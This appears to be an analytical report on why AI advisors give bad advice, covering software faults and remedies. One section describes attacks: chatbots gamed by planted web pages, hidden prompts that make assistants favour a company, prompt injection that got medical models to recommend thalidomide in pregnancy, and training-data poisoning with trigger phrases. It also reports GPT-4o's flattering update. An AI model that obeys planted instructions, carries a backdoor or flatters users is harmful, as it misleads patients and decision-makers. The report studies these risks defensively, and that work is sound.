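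Epic's sepsis model also had a fault in its training goal. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Because it used antibiotics as a predictor, a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them might then get an alert that partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion. Treating that alert as independent confirmation would be the double-counting described earlier.

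Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had adjusted it. It beat the first version at all four, but its results on the same measure still ranged from 82% to 92%. It did worst at two specialist centres, where patients were more complex and sepsis tended to start later.

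Errors of this kind are more common in some groups of patients than in others, even though they look scattered from one patient to the next. A hospital that treats many patients from the groups with more errors gets worse advice than the AI gives on average.

### Lost data, wrong codes and wrong thresholds

A sound model can give bad advice if it receives incomplete information. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume old sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which its Claude models write and edit software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the program was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

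The fault affected only sessions that had been idle, but the errors there varied depending on what Claude had lost. Claude Code mostly carries out tasks instead of advising on decisions, but an AI medical advisor that lost part of a patient's history could fail in the same way.

Errors are more regular when software translates data wrongly. When British GPs consider prescribing statins, they use QRISK2, a formula that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The company TPP built the formula into SystmOne, its patient record system, which used different medical codes. In Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected*, TPP said that the calculator already lacked some codes and that mistakes in matching the two coding systems had made this worse.

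The errors could make a patient's risk look too high or too low, according to the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices. For example, if the code for kidney disease did not reach the formula, every patient with kidney disease would get too low a score, while other patients' scores would be correct. According to a letter to GPs published by Pulse, the fault arose when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the medical record or searched for patients by their scores. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves avoided it.

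Settings that suit most cases can also fail on a few. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an organisation whose software warned doctors when a patient was on two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Someone had set it to ignore duplicates given by different routes. This makes sense for a shampoo and a tablet that contain the same antifungal drug, but it meant the software gave no warning when a patient was taking one anticoagulant by mouth and another by injection.

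A wrong alert threshold adds errors of one kind, either missed cases or false alarms. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second model, the University of Michigan would need to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would face many more false alarms if they used Michigan's. There is no report that either hospital system did so.

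### Updates that make an advisor worse

Users of an online advisor may not know that it has changed. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year:

- One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers.
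- Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. The same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

These errors occurred across subjects but were concentrated among some users, because someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next question sent there too. The advisor suddenly got worse for these users, as it did for the chess players, while other people noticed nothing. Users' reports therefore conflicted, which made the cause harder to find.

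In 2026 Anthropic also made two deliberate changes to Claude Code that it later reversed. In March it lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits were making the program appear frozen. Anthropic told users about this change and how to undo it, but most kept the lower default. In April it instructed the models to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and a later test showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

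Ordinary tests can easily miss a drop of that size. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, and its developer tests the old and new versions on separate sets of 500 questions. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two scores by about 2.6 percentage points, nearly as much as the real decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual significance level, the developer would need about 2,900 questions in each set. It would need fewer if both versions answered the same questions.

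### Uses that nobody tested

People may also use an advisor for something other than the task it was designed for. OpenAI wrote that one of the biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before it launched the update. Flattery could do a lot of harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, though it probably does little to someone asking an arithmetic question.

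The scores from Epic's second sepsis model are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and Epic recommends ignoring them. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a blood count. A nurse who took the lack of an alert for one of these patients as reassurance would be relying on scores that Epic recommends ignoring.

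This stage is the least well documented. In both examples the developer identified a gap, but neither OpenAI nor Wong and colleagues recorded specific decisions that went wrong because of it. The errors would be consistent because they would all occur in the untested use, and good results on the intended task would hide them.

### How long the faults lasted and who noticed

| Fault | Duration | Who noticed |
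|---|---|---|
| Reversed score, 2019 | one training run | the researchers, who had been asleep while it ran |
| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | about five days | users and OpenAI |
| Epic's first sepsis model | from 2018, with over 100 organisations still using it in 2025 | hospital researchers |
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | up to seven years, 2009 to 2016 | TPP |
| Three Claude bugs, 2025 | about six weeks | users |
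| Claude Code, less reasoning by default, 2026 | about five weeks | users |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | users |
| Claude Code, limit on length, 2026 | four days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |

The chatbot faults lasted days or weeks, while the medical ones lasted years. Chatbots have many users who can immediately notice a strange answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints before OpenAI withdrew the update. But a GP who sees a ten-year risk of 9% instead of 12% has nothing to compare it with, and the patient's later health will hardly ever reveal the mistake.

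The table probably makes faults look easier to find than they are, because it includes only faults that somebody found. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal review, cites a 2016 analysis in which Wright and others concluded that faults in clinical decision software are widespread and that existing checks are inadequate for catching them before they reach users.

Testing before launch failed to stop the fault in several of these cases. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users in a small trial liked it. Users' approval is a poor safeguard against a model that has learned to please them. In the fund experiment, too, satisfaction ratings barely differed between good and bad advice. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of Claude Code from the public. The bug that deleted reasoning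 also got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause. Poor answers alone are not enough to tell a fault from an attack.

None of the published accounts of these faults measured how they changed people's decisions. The reversed GPT-2 model was a research experiment with no users. OpenAI and Anthropic described what their models did wrong but not what users did as a result. Both studies of Epic's models measured how accurate the predictions were, and the 2026 study could not show whether the new version saved lives.

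The BMJ's *Computer error may have led to incorrect prescribing of statins* (2016) reported that thousands of patients might have wrongly started or stopped taking statins because of a fault in the QRISK2 calculator. TPP later said that the error had moved only a "handful" of the up to 270,000 affected patients across a treatment threshold, and the MHRA judged the overall risk to be low. NHS England (2017) offered practices £6.50 per affected patient towards the cost of reassessing them. Neither TPP's estimate nor the BMJ's was a count of patients whose treatment would have been different with a correct score, so neither establishes how much harm the fault did.

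## How malicious action produces bad advice

An attacker can cause many of the same errors as a deployment fault by changing what an advisor reads, what it learns from or what instructions it follows. What an attacker can do depends mostly on access:

- An outsider can publish or send material that the system will read.
- A data contaminator can get harmful documents into the data that a developer uses for training.
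- An insider or intruder can change the model, its instructions or the messages that pass between it and the user.
- An operator runs the advisor and may profit from decisions that are bad for the user.

Researchers have shown in tests that people in each of these positions could produce bad advice. Fewer real attacks have been reported, and most involve someone trying to sell something.

### Outsiders and the open web

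Chatbots that search the web rely on pages that anyone can publish. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. A BBC reporter falsely claimed on a personal website to be a champion hot-dog eater, and major chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours, according to India TV News' *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* explains that such tricks work best in "data voids". These are subjects that few reliable pages cover, so a chatbot has little to check a claim against.

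Those were demonstrations, but companies try similar things for profit. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that told AI assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. They came from 31 real businesses, some in health and finance, which hid them behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Someone who clicked one might get biased recommendations weeks later and have no reason to connect them with the button.

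Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier attacks on its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. But if an assistant does adopt a planted recommendation, the effect could be large. The chatbot in the fund experiment also followed a hidden instruction to promote one product, and investors made much worse choices when that product was wrong for them.

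It can be hard to tell whether an outsider has attacked a chatbot or just benefited from its mistakes. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as those impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. More than half of the answers that showed a risky site recommended it, and only 9% warned against it. Some of these sites clearly existed to deceive shoppers, but the tests don't show that anyone designed them to fool chatbots.

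### Planted instructions in medical conversations and images

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested planted instructions that tell a model to recommend a particular harmful treatment. They simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The target recommendations ranged from taking red ginseng for high blood pressure to taking thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, during pregnancy. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with the planted instructions and in 4 of 108 without them. In 75 of the 108 conversations with planted instructions, the models kept giving the bad advice when the patient asked follow-up questions.

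Larger models did little better, though the test was smaller. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended thalidomide to the pregnant patient in 14 of 15 conversations with planted instructions and in none of the 15 without them. Newer models may be better at resisting planted instructions.

In that smaller test, Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that altered messages on their way to the model. This gave the attacker more access than someone who publishes a web page would have, so the results show what an intruder could achieve but provide little evidence of how often a planted web page would succeed.

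Attackers can also put instructions inside an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, instructions hidden in medical images raised the share of lesions that GPT-4o missed from 22% to 89%. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 surgical video clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was normally right 80% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 45% when the researchers added misleading text to its instructions and to 50% when misleading text appeared throughout the video.

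Text that appeared only briefly misled Gemini 2.5 Pro less often, and the model was still right at least 71% of the time. On clips with visible bleeding, false text disguised as ordinary screen information also misled it less often than an obvious caption did. An attacker may therefore have to choose between text that works well and text that people are unlikely to notice. An attacker who can alter the model's copy of the video without changing what the surgeon sees would not face this choice.

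Neither image study tested doctors. A surgeon whose AI reports no bleeding can still see the blood, so there could be far fewer wrong decisions than wrong outputs. *Position* makes this point about attacks on AI in general. Its review of 9,275 papers on such attacks found only nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use the system.

### Contaminated training data

Putting harmful material into a model's training data is called poisoning. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Controlling that much data would be impractical for large models, which train on enormous amounts of text.

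Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger models trained on more text, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

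The poisoned models behaved normally until the input contained a trigger phrase, which made them produce gibberish. Gibberish is unlikely to mislead users because they can see that something is wrong. In other tests, the trigger made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The experiments show that small amounts of data can plant a hidden behaviour, but they do not show that this method can produce plausible wrong advice. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened the language switch, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

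*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores on standard tests stayed the same. The increase is modest, and it came from questions designed to draw out harmful answers. The researchers who ran the experiment also built a filter that checks a model's output against a database of medical knowledge, and it caught about 92% of the harmful content.

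*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found that models given extra training on poisoned data scored about the same on standard tests as clean models. A hospital choosing between models by those scores could not have told which ones were poisoned.

These are all demonstrations. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf, planted instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. That seems right, because an outsider who plants a web page can see within a day whether it works. Poisoning training data means waiting for a developer to collect the documents and train a model on them, and later training may undo the effect.

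### Changed instructions and changed models

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions that guide Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, which says the unauthorised change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours.

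Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for changes to Grok's prompt. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Both explanations come from xAI.

The change to Grok was easy to notice because people who asked about baseball got answers about South Africa. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, users might have assumed the answers were Grok's usual view, and the change might have lasted much longer.

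Someone who can alter the model itself could be more precise. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its parameters, and it performed about as well as before on other questions. Fan and colleagues describe an attacker who rewrites only the explanations, not the answers, so that the model's ordinary mistakes become more convincing.

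### Operators with something to sell

A system's operator can corrupt its advice without breaking into anything. Practice Fusion, which made software for patient records, asked an opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

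Practice Fusion admitted to the opioid scheme in a criminal case. The $145 million it agreed to pay in 2020 also settled civil allegations, including some about 13 other arrangements with drug companies. The Justice Department alleged that drug companies had chosen the criteria for some alerts and drafted their wording, and that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. No court ruled on the civil allegations.

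The software generated more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019, according to court documents cited in MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*. That figure doesn't measure harm. The Department of Justice says doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts, but they might have written many of them anyway.

Practice Fusion's alerts appeared when a patient met preset criteria, so they were much simpler than a modern AI model. But like anyone who uses an AI advisor today, the doctors received a recommendation from software they had reason to think was neutral, and they couldn't see who had paid for the advice.

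### Why a few important cases are enough

An attacker can save bad advice for the most valuable cases, which a fault would hit only by chance.

Suppose a company signs 1,000 contracts a year on an AI's advice, 990 of them worth $10,000 each and ten worth $5 million each. A fault that spoils a random 1% of the recommendations would affect ten contracts, worth about $600,000 in total on average. An attacker could affect $5 million by spoiling a single recommendation on one of the large contracts.

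Making few errors also helps the attacker keep the user's trust. In *Position*'s simulations, attacking more often was not necessarily more effective, because visible errors make people rely on the AI less. Those people were simulated, but the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly when they got feedback. *Position* also notes that people check advice more closely when mistakes have serious consequences, so the decision most valuable to an attacker may also be one of the hardest to influence.

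A narrow attack is also less likely to be reported, because it affects fewer people. A planted memory affects only the person who clicked the button, while a fault in a shared chatbot often misleads many users at once. If each affected user has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a wrong answer, an error that affects 1,000 users will almost certainly be reported at least once, but one that affects five has about a 5% chance.

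If every doctor in a department uses the same faulty advisor, a second opinion from a colleague may repeat the first mistake, and the agreement will make both doctors more confident. An attack can cause the same problem if it reaches many doctors, and Practice Fusion's alerts went to doctors across the country.

Accidental faults can last longer than attacks. Grok's strange answers stopped within hours, while the coding errors in QRISK2 lasted up to seven years. How long errors last seems to depend more on how visible they are than on whether someone caused them deliberately. A fault usually stays fixed once repaired, but an attacker can try again.

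### What random checks can find

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect a narrow attack. If an advisor is normally right 95% of the time and an attacker causes one more wrong answer in every 1,000, its accuracy falls to 94.9%.

An organisation could look for wrong answers directly by checking a random sample. If a share q of all answers is wrong, the chance that n checks include at least one wrong answer is

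1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of answers that are wrong | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

If an attacker makes a tenth as many errors, the organisation must do about ten times as many checks to have the same chance of finding one.

The table is optimistic because it assumes that the only wrong answers are the attacker's and that the person checking always recognises them. An advisor with an ordinary error rate of 5% gives about five wrong answers in every 100 without any attack, and a planted one may look no different. The organisation could instead test whether the error rate has risen. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.1% at the usual significance level, it would need about 750,000 answers from before the attack and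 as many from after it.

Random checks can also miss bad advice, however many are run. If a model gives bad advice only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, and none of the checked cases contains that phrase, every answer will look fine.

Choosing cases by importance works better than choosing them at random. In the contract example, checking ten contracts at random gives a 1% chance of including the one the attacker spoiled, while checking the ten largest is certain to include it. But this approach depends on guessing correctly what the attacker wants. A supplier wants the large contracts, but someone trying to steal data might only need the company to buy the wrong software for a few hundred dollars.

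### Whether attacks or faults are the larger risk

The most plausible attacks are commercial. An outsider needs only a website to attempt one, an operator already controls the product, and both can profit. There are real cases of each, although the evidence that they influenced advice is stronger for Practice Fusion than for the companies Microsoft found. Insider changes are also plausible, since xAI says it has had them, but few people have the necessary access and companies can restrict it further.

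The risk from poisoned training data is harder to judge. The experiments suggest that an attacker would need surprisingly few documents, but they do not show whether the effect would persist in a much larger model and produce believable advice. The evidence is weakest for sabotage meant purely to cause bad decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that criminals might attack surgical AI to extort money, or states might do so to disrupt hospitals, but none of the real cases described here was of that kind.

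A company that promotes its product through a chatbot has no reason to make the chatbot wrong about anything else. Commercial attacks are therefore likely to produce advisors that are accurate overall and misleading on one kind of question. An advisor that is nearly always wrong would be little use to most attackers, because people would soon stop using it. That kind of advisor is more likely to result from a fault, such as a reversed score or two swapped labels.

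Ordinary faults may well do more harm than attacks. They can arise without anyone intending them, from something as routine as a software update or a move to a new hospital. A single fault can also affect many patients, as the QRISK2 errors did. Most of the evidence on attacks comes from simulations and counts of attempts. Attacks may do more harm per error, but they would have to be fairly common to do as much harm in total. In the contract example, the large contract that an attack spoils is worth about 83 times as much as the average contract that a fault would affect, so attacks would do more total harm only if there were more than one for every 83 or so recommendations that faults spoiled.

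Known cases probably undercount attacks more than faults, because attackers try to hide their work. Practice Fusion's alerts ran for years, and the evidence of bias was in the company's dealings with its sponsors, which doctors could not see. Even so, for most everyday advice, a fault is more likely than an attack to cause a bad recommendation. The risk of an attack is greatest when a single decision is worth a lot to someone other than the user.

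## Tests of warnings, training and independent judgment

A remedy for misleading advice has to help people be accurate when the advice is wrong and still let them benefit when it is right. Getting people to ignore all advice is the simplest way to stop bad advice from misleading them, but then they lose the good advice too.

The person in the earlier examples is right 70% of the time when working alone, and accepts half of the useful corrections and 30% of the wrong ones. The table shows how two hypothetical remedies would affect this person.

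| | Accuracy when the advice is right | Accuracy when the advice is wrong | Overall, with an 80% accurate advisor | Overall, with a 40% accurate advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 85% | 49% | 77.8% | 63.4% |
| Ignores all advice | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts 40% of useful corrections and 15% of wrong ones | 82% | 59.5% | 77.5% | 68.5% |

In a study that used only wrong advice, ignoring all advice would look like the best remedy, because it adds 21 percentage points. With the good advisor, it subtracts about 8 points overall. The remedy in the last row halves harmful switches and reduces helpful ones by a fifth. It makes almost no difference with the good advisor but adds 5 points with the bad one, so its value depends on how often the advisor is likely to be wrong.

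Some people already make this trade-off without any remedy, as Liu found among the art participants and, to a lesser extent, the dermatologists.

### Warnings

Vicente and Matute tested warnings on their Lindsay Syndrome task, in which an AI is always wrong on one kind of tissue sample and right on all the others. In the first experiment, they told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. In the second, half of 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

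| Experiment | What people read | Errors on the critical samples with the AI | Errors after losing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
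| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, stating the AI's risk of error worked better than stating its accuracy, although the two messages give the same information. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the wording matters. Only the message about errors produced a significant improvement over no message, and only in the second half of the phase with the AI, when students given no message were following the AI's mistakes more often than at the start.

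The message about errors probably worked by making students look at the samples more carefully, because it did not give them a better idea of the AI's accuracy. Students who had read nothing about accuracy followed the AI's errors most, yet of the three groups they gave the closest estimate afterwards of how often it had been wrong (22%, compared with the true figure of 17%).

The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but hardly helped in the third while people had the AI. Warned people with the AI made eight times as many errors on the critical samples as people who worked without it. After losing the AI, warned people no longer differed significantly in errors from people who had never had it, but unwarned people still did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduces inherited errors. The evidence for this is weaker because the warned and unwarned groups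 did not differ significantly from each other at that stage.

These experiments can't show how much a warning reduces the benefit of right advice. People made few errors on the other samples with or without a warning, but they could classify those samples without the AI, so the advice gave them almost no benefit. On a harder task, the loss could be considerable. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. In the image-sorting experiments, the instruction to be sceptical also slightly reduced the benefit of right advice, without reducing the harm from wrong advice.

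A more specific warning might improve both results. The AI's errors all fell on one kind of sample, which the overall error rate of 20% does not show. People warned about that kind could check those samples carefully and keep accepting the advice on the rest. None of the three experiments tested such a warning.

### Judging before seeing the advice

People who have to answer before they see AI advice can compare it with their own judgment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested whether this protects their final decision from AI errors. In the first of its two experiments, 150 people from Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. An AI's assessment matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

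Half of the participants judged each case themselves, then saw the AI's assessment and either confirmed or changed it. The other half confirmed or changed the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgment. The table shows how many were right on the third case.

| | People who judged first | People who saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision with the AI's assessment in view | 43.2% | 34.2% |

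The people who judged first made much more accurate judgments of their own than the other group because they had not yet seen the AI's wrong advice. Their accuracy fell by 23 points when they saw it. They were still slightly more accurate than the other group when both could see the AI's assessment, but that difference could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases with clearer statements, and the AI was wrong on three. When they could see its assessment, 31.3% of those who judged first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

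Few people accepted the wrong assessment outright. Of the 74 who judged first in the first experiment, only 10 agreed with the AI in the end, and 32 were right. The other 32 must have chosen the only remaining option, a medium probability of guilt. The wrong advice therefore seems to have led many people to hedge, and counting only agreement with the AI would miss most of the errors.

Judging first may have worked less well because participants made their final decision by confirming or changing the AI's assessment instead of their own, which made the AI's answer the default. The paper also describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, in which judging first was more successful. People who answered before seeing wrong advice did better than those who saw it first, though the advice still had some influence on them.

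It's unclear how judging first affects the benefit of correct advice, because for the cases where the AI was right, the paper compares only the judgments people made without the assessment in view. The veterinary radiologists described earlier agreed with the AI less often, even when it was right, if they had to give a provisional diagnosis first, so judging first can have a drawback.

### A tutorial on one's own mistakes

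People who know how often they are wrong should, in principle, make better decisions about when to take advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people two sets of six multiple-choice logical reasoning questions. Participants answered each question before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was wrong on two questions in each set. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right.

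Between the two sets, about half of the participants did a tutorial with four more questions. Whenever they got one wrong, the tutorial showed them the right answer and explained why theirs was wrong. The others answered the same four questions without feedback.

Of those who did the tutorial, 87 had misjudged their score on the first set, by 1.67 questions on average. Their average error fell to 1.14 questions on the second set. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the tutorial, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and those people could only have stayed the same or got worse.

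Better self-assessment did not make people more accurate when the advice was wrong. In Liu's reanalysis, the tutorial changed accuracy on those questions by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −8.9 to +6.0), so a large benefit is unlikely. On the second set, He and colleagues also found no significant effect of the tutorial on overall accuracy or on how often people accepted useful corrections.

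The tutorial may have helped some people and harmed others. Among the 50 who had overestimated their score, accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, which could be due to chance. Among the 37 who had underestimated it, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the second group learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI. Luck is another likely reason, because people who score higher than they expected have often guessed well and can't count on doing so again. The comparison includes only people who did the tutorial, so it can't separate the two explanations.

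Even perfect self-assessment would be of limited use, because someone who knows they got three out of six questions right still doesn't know which three, and so can't tell which recommendations to accept. Information about where the AI fails may be more useful. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which a brief lesson on how a model's performance varies between kinds of data made people rely on it less for data unlike its training data.

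### Explanations that spoil good advice

Developers often add explanations to help users tell good advice from bad, but explanations did little to protect the clinicians in the respiratory-failure experiment from a biased model. Explanations can also make right advice less useful. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues had 22 master's students solve 19 logic puzzles with what looked like ChatGPT. The researchers had written its answers, 13 of which were right. Seven of the right answers came with a good explanation and six with a misleading one.

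In one puzzle, students had to find the word that did not belong. The AI correctly picked "flowers" but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

Students were significantly less accurate when the AI gave a right answer with a misleading explanation (p < 0.001), and the drop was largest among the weakest students. Students' confidence did not differ significantly, which suggests that they hadn't noticed anything wrong. The AI's right answers helped them on balance, even with misleading explanations.

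Cabitza and colleagues call the study exploratory because it was small. The good and misleading explanations also accompanied different puzzles, so puzzle difficulty may account for some of the difference. If the result holds up, checking an advisor's answers is not enough to show that they will help its users.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Warnings, tutorials and explanations all try to help one person judge the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a procedure in which nobody has to judge it:

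1. A person and an AI answer the same question separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers the question, and that answer is final.

Suppose that both people have accuracy h, the AI has accuracy a, and all of them make their errors independently. The final answer to a yes-or-no question is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person is right too. This gives

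accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah = h² + 2ah(1 − h)

When the AI is right, the tree's final answer is right if at least one of the two people is right, but when the AI is wrong, both people must be right. If each person is right 70% of the time, the tree is right on 91% of the cases the AI gets right and 49% of those it gets wrong.

It follows from the formula that the tree is more accurate than one person alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time, however skilled the people are. Below 50%, it does harm. Here is what happens on 1,000 questions with people who are 70% accurate and an AI that is 40% accurate:

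| First person | AI | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 280 | 280 |
| right | wrong | 420 | 294 |
| wrong | right | 120 | 84 |
| wrong | wrong | 180 | 0 |

The tree gets 658 questions right, while one person alone would get 700. The second person has to answer 540 questions. On another 180, the first person and the AI make the same mistake and nobody checks it. If the AI were 80% accurate, the tree would get 826 right and the second person would have to answer only 380.

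### How the tree performs on real decisions

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with a majority vote of three people, using six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrests. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. In their simulations, the tree worked best when the AI's mistakes differed from people's. If the AI and people make nearly the same decisions, the tree can't outperform both the AI alone and the majority vote.

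Four of the same researchers then compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in *Beyond AI advice*. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). However, this advantage came entirely from cases where the AI was right:

| | Tree compared with ordinary advice | Tree compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +10.4 points | +15.9 points |
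| AI wrong | −11.9 points | −17.2 points |

The tree therefore benefits more from good advice but does worse when the advice is wrong. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people given ordinary advice accepted only 34% of such corrections. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person often made the same mistake as the AI, rejecting its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people given ordinary advice.

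At those rates, the tree would beat ordinary advice only if the AI were right more than about 53% of the time. It would beat people working alone if the AI were right more than about 52% of the time, which is close to the 50% in the formula. The tree did so well because the AI was right 77% of the time across the ten datasets.

Its main drawback is the extra labour. The second person decided 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so 1,000 cases would take 1,200 to 1,490 human decisions instead of 1,000. An organisation could limit the expense by having junior staff answer first and experts settle the disagreements. Weak performers did 17 points better in a tree with a strong second person than with ordinary advice, but with a weak second person, performers at every level did slightly worse.

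The comparison may overstate the tree's advantage for two reasons. First, ordinary advice involved only one person per case, so some of the advantage may come from having a second person. A fairer test would also give people with ordinary advice a colleague to settle their disagreements with the AI. Second, the researchers built the tree from answers people had given when working alone. In a real workplace, the first person might try less hard, knowing a colleague would handle any disagreement.

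Ordinary advice does better than the tree when people have little ability of their own. In the hotel-review dataset, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so asking a second person was little better than chance. People who received the AI's verdict and knew its accuracy beat the tree by 6 percentage points. Ordinary advice can also do better if people are good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or if the AI is wrong so often that people benefit from mostly ignoring it.

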